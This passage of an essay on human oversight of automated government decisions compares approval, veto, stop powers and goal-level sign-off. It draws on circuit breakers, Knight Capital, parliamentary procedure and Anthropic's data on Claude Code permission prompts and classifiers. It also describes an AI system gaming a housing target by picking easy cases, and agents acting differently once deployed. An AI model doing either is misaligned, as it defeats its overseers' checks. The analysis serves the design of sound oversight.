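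Regulators have little to gain from removing safeguards for the sake of speed, so their doubts about the human in the loop are more credible than a supplier's would be. In Britain, they also have an alternative in the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named senior people answerable for parts of a financial firm's business. A bank could let an agent approve thousands of loans without a signature on each, and the regulator would still know which manager to question.

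The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the regime provides a full answer when AI makes decisions on its own, because many new tools differ in kind from the older systems managers were used to supervising. Even if a manager can show that she tested the agent, read the monitoring reports and planned for failure, the agent may still behave in a way she had no reason to expect. Holding her accountable would then protect the bank's customers only if she could limit what the agent did or switch it off before the losses grew.

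## Approving in advance compared with the power to veto or stop

A bank manager who can switch off a lending agent doesn't approve its loans, and they all go ahead if she does nothing. In contrast, no refusal leaves the office until Ms Hall approves it.

### What happens when nobody acts

Which default is worse depends on the error rate. Suppose Ms Hall has no time for a file. Holding it up does some harm, *D*. Letting it through does harm *H* if the decision is wrong, and the chance of that is *e*. A veto is the better default if

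e × H < D.

If the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, holding up every file makes sense only if a wrong decision does more than 200 times as much harm as a delay. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation assumes that Ms Hall would catch every error.

The right choice between approval and veto can differ within one office. A family may lose its home if a benefit award comes late, while the department can sometimes recover money it paid by mistake, so awards could go out unless an official objects. But the department has good reason to require approval before ending someone's payments, because the recipient keeps that income until an official decides.

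If Ms Hall signs files unread to meet a target, they take effect just as they would if she had a veto and never used it. The only difference is that the record wrongly shows that she agreed.

### Noticing too late

A director with stop authority usually acts on a pattern of mistakes, so some people are harmed before she can know there is anything to stop. A department that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes 50 wrong decisions a day. If a fault is causing these errors, it will have produced 1,500 wrong decisions if somebody notices it after 30 days, and 18,250 if nobody notices it for a year. The total is daily decisions times the error rate times the number of days, so noticing a fault in half the time prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate.

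A waiting period would help. If refusals took effect a week after the system issued them, stopping the system on day 30 would keep the last seven days' mistakes, 350 of the 1,500, from taking effect. Someone would still have to find the other 1,150 people and reopen their cases, which requires logs that cover the whole month. The wait would also delay every correct refusal by a week.

Small faults take time to detect. Suppose four officials recheck a random 100 of each day's 10,000 decisions, and a fault raises the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. Their sample will contain about one error a day instead of one every two days, and counts this small vary a lot by chance. The excess would take about 18 days to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance. By then the fault would have caused about 900 wrong decisions. A fault that spoiled 10% of decisions would put about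 ten errors in the first day's sample, but it would have caused 1,000 wrong decisions by that evening.

### Programmers who stopped reading the requests

Many programmers have now tried both approval and intervention with AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and 62% of users have switched such requests off at some point.

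Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 89% of the same commands.

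The testers would have added very little to the classifier. It blocked 937 dangerous commands, and they refused only six that it had let through. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 would still have got past both.

Anthropic sells this product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic also gives no matching figures for how often the testers or the classifier wrongly refused harmless commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what one would expect of Ms Hall after her fiftieth file.

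Under the new default, the classifier has the veto. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users pay more attention to larger and rarer questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A user may reject a good plan because they want something else, but users evidently read plans more carefully than commands.

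In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, which managers call supervision by exception. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

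The evidence for active supervision is fairly weak. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same users as not intervening much more often, and about nine turns in ten ran without interruption. The increase in interruptions also doesn't show that people caught more errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance.

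Even if supervision by exception works for programmers, ministers can learn only a little from it. A programmer has requested the work herself, sees it within minutes and can run it to check that it does what she wanted. If it doesn't, she can usually restore the previous version. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A minister never sees most of the refusals her department sends, and she can't test one by running it. The first person to notice a mistake will probably be the claimant, who has no easy way to reach the minister.

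### Rules that take effect unless Parliament objects

The British Parliament has long held a veto over decisions closer to a minister's ordinary work. Acts of Parliament often leave the details to a *statutory instrument*, a set of rules that a minister makes. *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) describes the most common procedure. The minister signs the instrument into law and then presents it to Parliament. Either House can annul it within 40 days, and if neither does, Parliament counts as having consented.

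Annulments are extremely rare. The House of Commons last annulled an instrument in October 1979, when it rejected an order on the price of paraffin, and UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* still gives 1979 as the latest date. Hansard (2002), the official parliamentary record, contains a list of rejections since 1945, which may be incomplete. The list includes only one annulment by the House of Lords, of election rules for London in February 2000.

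The yearly figures in Hansard's *Statutory Instruments* add up to 8,766 instruments under this procedure between the parliamentary sessions of 1973–74 and 1983–84. The Commons annulled four of them, about one in 2,200, and the government itself proposed two of the four. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, counted 17 rejections among 170,000 instruments of all kinds since 1950, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation*.

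Members of the Commons have trouble even getting a debate, because the government controls the timetable. Ministers presented 904 instruments under this procedure in the 2019–21 session. Members tried to annul 13, and the Commons debated eight of those, five of them after the 40 days had expired. The median debate lasted 70 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for instruments that the Commons had to approve. Vangimalla and West call debate length a blunt measure, but the difference resembles the one between the agent's plans and its commands, since people spent more time on the matters they had chosen to question.

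Defenders of the procedure can argue that annulments are rare because ministers avoid making rules that Parliament would reject, but these counts can't test that. A researcher would have to compare drafts from before and after officials learned of an objection, or count the instruments that ministers replaced once a member had moved to annul them. The government itself proposed two of the annulments, both in 1975, which shows that ministers sometimes abandoned their own rules, but Hansard doesn't record why. As with the British monarch's unused power to refuse assent, the rarity of annulments could mean that the threat works or that nobody fears it. The threat is probably weak in the Commons, where the government decides whether most debates happen and usually has a majority.

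The Lords can get a debate more easily, but they risk losing their veto if they use it. After they rejected regulations on tax credits in 2015, the government threatened to limit their powers. The *Strathclyde Review* (2015) offered three ways to give the Commons the decisive role, including removing the Lords from the procedure altogether.

### When people are too slow to stop a system

Parliament has 40 days to act, but an automated system can do serious damage in under an hour. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a program the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated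 it. An earlier change had left the program unable to detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading and made about four million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

Staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but these weren't meant as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The firm had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff tried to repair this one while it was running. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them too.

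The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew evenly over the 45 minutes, the account passed its limit within the first second. No employee could have reacted that quickly, but a program that compared the position with the limit could have.

SEC rules also required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls complied with the rules. Less than five months before the loss, he signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and he didn't notice the difference.

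Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), an essay by an engineer, warns against treating the SEC's order as a proper post-mortem. The warning is fair, because a regulator's list of missing safeguards explains which rules a firm broke but doesn't prove that the safeguards would have worked.

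American stock exchanges have automatic market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply late in the afternoon. In March 2020, the index triggered the 7% halt on four days, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt and kept it open until trading resumed. Nobody on the call had to decide whether to stop the market, so they could concentrate on restarting it safely.

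The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading on time, although about 5,000 late options trades were cancelled. It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The New York Stock Exchange thought they had, while the SEC considered the evidence inconclusive but saw no sign of harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile right after trading resumed, but concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

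An automatic stop responds only to what it measures. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without reaching the 10% fall that would have halted trading. A benefits office could halt its letters automatically if the number of refusals moved too far from normal. Suppose it usually refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 claimants a day. That number would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 46, so 300 extra refusals would stand out clearly, but the 50 wrongful refusals a day in the earlier example would not. Automatic stops therefore suit large, sudden faults, and officials would still have to recheck files to find small, persistent ones.

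### What a usable stop needs

The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is of little use to an official who doesn't know that anything is wrong. She needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the system, and someone must be responsible for responding to it. Even an independent alarm can fail, and in 2022 the index that triggers the US stock market's circuit breakers still had no completely independent backup.

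She also needs enough time to stop the system after the alarm and before it does harm. If the system works too quickly for that, a program has to stop it first, and she then decides when to restart it.

Stopping must leave people reasonably safe. A stock market can close for fifteen minutes without much harm, but if a benefits office stops, people are left without money. The office needs a fallback rule, such as continuing existing payments and making a provisional payment on each new claim.

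Staff must then be able to take over. Deciding 10,000 claims a day by hand, at twenty minutes each, would require about 417 officials working eight-hour days. A department that had kept only 40 officials could decide 960 claims a day, so it would need to work out in advance which claims were most urgent.

Finally, she must be able to use the power in good faith without suffering for it. A director who halts the system over a false alarm causes a visible delay, while one who waits can say that the evidence was unclear. The Lords' experience with tax credits shows that even a legislature can face retaliation. A trigger fixed in advance reduces this problem, because nobody has to defend a personal decision to stop. South Korea's stock exchange halted trading for 20 minutes in July 2026 after a fall of more than 8% (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*,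 2026), and had by then used its circuit breaker at least eight times. It halted trading again in October (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026).

### Systems a government cannot switch off

A government that depends on an AI system might never use its power to stop it. Suppose that switching off a faulty benefits system would make 10,000 people a day wait for a decision, and that leaving it on would harm 50 people a day. A minister could reasonably keep it running unless each wrong decision is more than 200 times as harmful as a delay. If the department has dismissed its caseworkers, the delays will be longer and the case for leaving the system on will be stronger.

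A staged shutdown makes stopping less disruptive. If the fault affects only spinal injury claims, and there are 200 of these a day, the 40 officials can take over all of them while the system handles the rest. The minister can then act on weaker evidence because a false alarm does less harm. But somebody has to locate the fault correctly, which Knight's staff failed to do.

The department could also run a second system in parallel. If an older version or a rival supplier's product handled 5% of claims every day, the department would know that it worked and could expand it in an emergency. This is expensive, and it helps only if the second system doesn't have the same fault.

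Rehearsals show whether the power to stop a system works in practice. Important firms in the American market must take part in at least one circuit-breaker test a year, confirm that they can receive the messages that stop and restart trading, and report any they could not process. The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of a real halt. They also review any market fall of more than 5% to learn from near misses. If a benefits department switched its system off for one working day each quarter, the system would be off for about 1.6% of working days, and the department would learn how long the backlog took to clear.

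These precautions cost money every year, and their value may not be obvious until an emergency, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut them. If a government won't pay for any of them, the objection holds, and the government's power to stop the system is as ceremonial as signing approvals without reading them.

### What a veto keeps of the signature

A veto can easily preserve a signature's legal effect, but it is much weaker evidence that someone checked. If Ms Hall vetoes one refusal and lets 9,999 others stand, the record shows only that she looked at the one she vetoed, unless the office also logs which files she opened.

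A veto preserves some answerability, because a tribunal can ask a named veto-holder why she didn't intervene. Her answer will be useful if an alarm reached her in time and she had the means to act. But the fact that she didn't veto a decision doesn't show who made it. Parliament's procedure avoids this problem because a minister has already signed the instrument and remains answerable for it when Parliament lets it pass. If the benefits department replaced Ms Hall's signature with a veto and changed nothing else, the man with the spinal injury could find out who had failed to stop the department from refusing him, but not who had made the decision.

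## Signing goals and constraints instead of decisions

With goal-level sign-off, the man whose claim was refused could learn who decided it, because a minister would have signed the rules behind the refusal. She could also give a page of rules far more attention than an official can give the hundredth file of the day. But her signature identifies the decision-maker only if the rules settle the important choices, and ordinary political goals leave many of those choices open.

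### Ten thousand homes

Suppose a housing minister orders an AI system to reduce homelessness as far as possible with 10,000 new homes. She caps spending at £2 billion and forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex or disability. No official will approve individual tenancies.

In this invented country, 12,000 homeless families live in hostels and hotels, each with one parent and two children on average. Another 6,000 people, all single adults, sleep on the street. A home costs £200,000 for either group, because single adults need smaller flats but also support staff. The system could produce either of these plans.

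| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Homes for families | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Flats for single adults | 0 | 6,000 |
| People housed | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Children housed | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| People still sleeping on the street | 6,000 | 0 |
| Cost | £2 billion | £2 billion |

Both plans use every home, stay within the cap and don't depend on race, religion, sex or disability. Reasonable people could defend either, because Plan A houses 12,000 more people and Plan B ends rough sleeping.

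The system's choice depends on how it measures homelessness. Each home that goes to a rough sleeper instead of a family takes one person off the street and leaves three in a hostel. The system will choose Plan A if it counts everyone without a home equally, and Plan B if it counts one person on the street as more than three people in hostels. The dispute is entirely about this weighting, which the minister's order doesn't specify. An engineer may have set it, or the system may have inferred it from old official reports. The order fits both plans equally well, so her signature is no evidence that she chose either. Presenting the result as the plan that reduces homelessness "most" would be values laundering.

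The ministry can't use the ban on discrimination to choose between the plans. If most rough sleepers are men and most lone parents are women, Plan A disadvantages men and Plan B disadvantages women. A court that looked at unequal effects might ask the ministry to justify whichever plan it used.

### Proposals for dividing the work

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed separating political choices from technical ones by having a country vote on values but bet on beliefs. His proposal originally had nothing to do with AI. Elected representatives would define national welfare and manage its measurement afterwards, while speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. In the usual design, traders in one market predict welfare if the government adopts a policy, and traders in another predict it if the government doesn't. The government chooses the option with the higher predicted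 welfare, and the organisers cancel bets on the other. AI systems could do the betting or simply supply forecasts. But a ministry's system, unlike a speculator, has no money of its own to lose if it forecasts badly.

Hanson's representatives would have to decide how to count rough sleepers before anyone could bet on the homes. That is an advantage over the minister's order, because the ratio would be in the text they voted on. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily, and the housing example gives him some support. The minister may sincerely think that everyone should count equally until she sees that 6,000 people would stay on the street. Hanson doesn't treat the arrangement as simple, and he works through 33 design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013).

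Futarchy interested some blockchain developers. Ethereum (2014), a blockchain project, described it as voting on a metric instead of on particular policies. Vitalik Buterin, one of the project's founders, has since suggested a related arrangement for AI. The Daily Hodl (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as favouring an open market to which anyone can contribute a model, and where anyone could check the models or a human jury could evaluate them. He considers this more robust than relying on a single language model, because the models would differ and their makers and outside speculators would have a reason to find and correct faults.

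In the housing programme, competing models would propose who gets the homes, and people would set the terms of the contest and judge the results. A jury that saw both plans would at least notice that there was a choice. But a dozen unelected jurors would then be settling national policy. They would be better placed to judge whether a plan carried out the minister's priority than to choose the priority for her.

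The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control by doing different work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint project, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. His conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), divides software engineering into three layers. People decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver something they understand well enough to answer for. He says AI is shortening only the coding, which he estimates is about a third of the work, so the job would still take about two-thirds as long even if coding took no time.

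By that measure, a minister who signs one sentence about homelessness has skipped most of the work that Narayanan leaves to people. To do it, her staff would have to find out who is homeless, propose a ratio, test the system on past cases and track who gets the homes.

Even a complete order doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may get the same 70% of tasks right every time, or may fail unpredictably on any of them. If it always failed on the same 30%, the ministry could give those cases to officials, but if its failures were unpredictable, the ministry wouldn't know which cases to give them. His team found that leading models had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks that, for now, an agent can combine only two of three things: general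 purpose, high-stakes use and full automation. A general-purpose agent that assigned homes without review would combine all three.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) focuses more on the constraints on an order than on its goal. It proposes that AI agents serve the people they work for only within the law and refuse illegal instructions. Legislators have already approved many of the necessary constraints, such as the core of criminal law. Much earlier scholarship assumed that programmers would have to translate a few legal rules into code, but current models can read statutes directly. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases.

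They think the proposal matters especially for governments. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, and an AI agent may be more willing than a human employee to follow an unlawful order. If the minister illegally told the housing system to skip towns that had voted against her, a law-following agent would refuse, as some officials would have done. This could replace part of the protection that citizens lose when a government no longer needs hundreds of officials to carry out its orders.

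The protection depends on the agent refusing. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that governments must verify this before they entrust agents with power, including by checking that agents obey the law when told to break it. Passing such a test is good evidence but not proof, since an agent may behave differently once it is in use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints and the proposal's main legal innovation, which would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the technology "plausibly desirable", which is suitably cautious. Law-following also doesn't solve the minister's problem, because both housing plans are lawful and a perfectly law-abiding agent would still have to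 choose between them.

### How American law limits delegation

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do, and have struggled to tell when an agency was pursuing its own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law for rules about delegating to AI. He focuses mainly on using AI to govern AI, for example to set the level of risk at which a company must evaluate a model thoroughly, but the rules also help with the housing order.

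When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a rule that Caputo traces to a 1928 case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States*. The instruction to reduce homelessness with 10,000 homes would probably meet that standard because it gives the system a purpose and some limits, but it permits both plans. An order can therefore meet the standard and still leave the main political choice to whoever carries it out.

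American courts are stricter about what they call *major questions*, matters of great significance on which Congress must be extremely explicit about the power it delegates. If ministers had to meet the same standard, an order that decides whether 6,000 people stay on the street would have to mention those people. Caputo suggests that a few subjects, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need rules that humans design themselves or whose design they instruct and oversee closely.

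Courts that can't judge an agency's science check its procedure instead, and they also require the agency to give its true reasons, not plausible ones it made up later. The housing ministry could likewise require the system to record, as it makes the plan, how it weighs hostels against the street. The ministry could also publish the plan for comment before assigning any homes. A homelessness charity would probably notice within minutes that Plan A had no flats for rough sleepers.

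Caputo would let AI do much of the research and detailed work behind a risk threshold, but he thinks an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result. He calls his analysis preliminary. The comparison between agencies and AI systems is also imperfect. A housing agency's staff live in the society they serve and know many things that aren't in its statute. They would know without a written rule not to separate a mother from her children to fill two small flats.

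### What the order leaves out

Economists call a contract *complete* if it settles what should happen in every possible situation. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models and concludes that complete contracts for AI systems are infeasible. This is plausible because even twenty yes-or-no facts about a household produce more than a million combinations, too many for a minister to decide in advance.

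People also have trouble writing complete contracts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* lists several reasons, including unintended errors, difficulty enforcing terms and the effort of thinking and drafting. It finds similar problems in AI, where designers make mistakes and some valuable things are hard to measure. It credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield with connecting the two subjects. They argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms, and they want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way.

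Current models can probably fill the easy gaps, since they have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find acceptable. For example, a model is unlikely to need a special rule about mothers and children. But the public disagrees about the choice between hostels and the street, so there is no implied term for the system to find.

The system should return a choice of that kind to the minister. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* uses the term "moral limits" for tasks that may require a human to make a moral judgment. To find such choices, the system could search for the plans that satisfy the order but differ most from each other, and ask the minister to choose whenever they differ by more than, say, 500 homes. A hundred such questions a year, at an hour each, would take about 6% of her working time. Five thousand would take more than three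 working years, and she would be back to approving decisions she had no time to read. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to keep the number of questions manageable, so the system will settle many smaller questions of value itself.

Published test cases could reduce the number of questions. Before signing, the minister might decide fifty invented cases, such as whether a man who has slept on the street for three years comes before a family that has spent six months in a hotel. Her decisions would show the public what she meant, and engineers could check whether the system makes the same ones. Some cases would have to stay secret, because a supplier could tune its system to the published ones.

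### When the target stops measuring the goal

A system can also meet its target without achieving much. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's work on four mechanisms by which systems pursue a target too far.

If the minister's target is the number of households that move into a home, the system does equally well by choosing people who would soon have found one anyway. They may even be the easiest to place, because more of them have jobs and references. Suppose the system places 10,000 households. The ministry would report that number whichever households the system chose. But if 4,000 of them would have found a home within a year anyway, the programme has made a difference to only 6,000 by the end of that year. If only 500 would have, it has made a difference to 9,500.

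Sampled audits can uncover some of this, depending on what the auditors look for. If they check 300 random tenancies and find no breach of the rules, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all tenancies involve a breach. But under Plan A, none of those files would reveal that the programme had left out rough sleepers, because every file would concern a family that was homeless. The auditors would also have to compare the tenants as a group with the people still waiting, and estimate how many tenants would have found homes without help. They should keep some measures out of the system's target, so that it has no reason to improve those figures without improving the results.

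Audit findings are of little use if all the homes already have tenants. The minister could release the homes in four batches of 2,500, with her approval expiring after each, so that the programme would stop unless she signed again. If the first audit found no rough sleepers among the tenants, she could still redirect the remaining 7,500 homes. However, she may come to renew her approval out of habit, and homes would stand empty if she hesitated. A short extension for the most urgent cases would limit the harm from delay.

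### Who interprets the goal and who drafts it

Anyone who can decide what "homeless" means can change the plan without changing the order the minister signed. If the supplier's engineers stopped counting people who sleep in cars, those people would lose their chance of a home.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 2024. Courts had long deferred to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that gave the agencies power, and the Court decided, in Caputo's summary, that this gave them too much autonomy with too little oversight. A ministry could apply the same principle by letting the system propose interpretations and having a tribunal, or an official outside the programme, settle disputed ones. Publishing each ruling would show how the order's meaning had changed. Law-following agents would need this arrangement too, because an agent that must obey a ban on discrimination has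 to decide what counts as discrimination.

The minister may not have written the goal either. A busy ministry will probably ask an AI system to draft it, perhaps the same system that will carry it out, and the draft may already include a recommended ratio. She would then approve the goal much as a Ming emperor approved his secretaries' slips. Seeing only one ratio would be a problem, but AI could still be very helpful by showing her the consequences of ten different ratios in an afternoon.

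Independent evaluators could use a different AI system to write a rival draft. They could also search for plans that satisfy the official text but the minister would reject. If they found one, the text would not be ready to sign. Evaluators whom the ministry chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for parliament to appoint them.

The ministry also needs staff who can understand the evaluators' report. Narayanan warns against using agents as black boxes and describes a "dependence spiral" in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose whatever skill they had. Officials who have never designed a housing programme may not recognise a bad one, even with a clear explanation.

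### What the minister can answer for

If the minister saw both plans and signed for Plan A, she can fairly answer for the 6,000 people still on the street. She owes them an explanation, and she can tell them that she put children first. Voters can accept that or remove her. If she signed only the original order, she can't honestly explain the choice between the plans, because she never made it. She is answerable for signing something so vague, and her position resembles that of the general who gives robots the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed.

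To answer for the programme, she has to know:

- what the target counts and what it leaves out
- who gains and who loses under the main alternatives
- how often the system breaks a rule, and in what kinds of case
- what the system does when the order gives no answer
- who can change or stop the system, and how quickly

A capable minister might learn this about one programme in three days. Forty programmes would take her 120 days, about half her working year. If a government gives one person too many goals to sign, goal-level sign-off can therefore become ceremonial for the same reason as Ms Hall's signature.

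She is less clearly to blame for results that nobody foresaw. Suppose the system passes its tests and then cuts costs by moving families 200 miles from their children's schools. If she had arranged proper monitoring, it would be unfair to blame her for the first month's moves. But she would be to blame if complaints reached her in the second month and the moves were still going on in the sixth.

Her signature does least for a person whose case the system got wrong. If the system has recorded a man as housed when he sleeps on the street, hearing about her priorities doesn't help him. He needs an official who can open his file, correct the record and put him back in line for a home. Under either plan, 8,000 of the 18,000 households miss out. If a tenth of them appealed and each appeal took two hours, one official could handle the appeals in a year. Spending two hours on every application would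 take that official more than twenty years.
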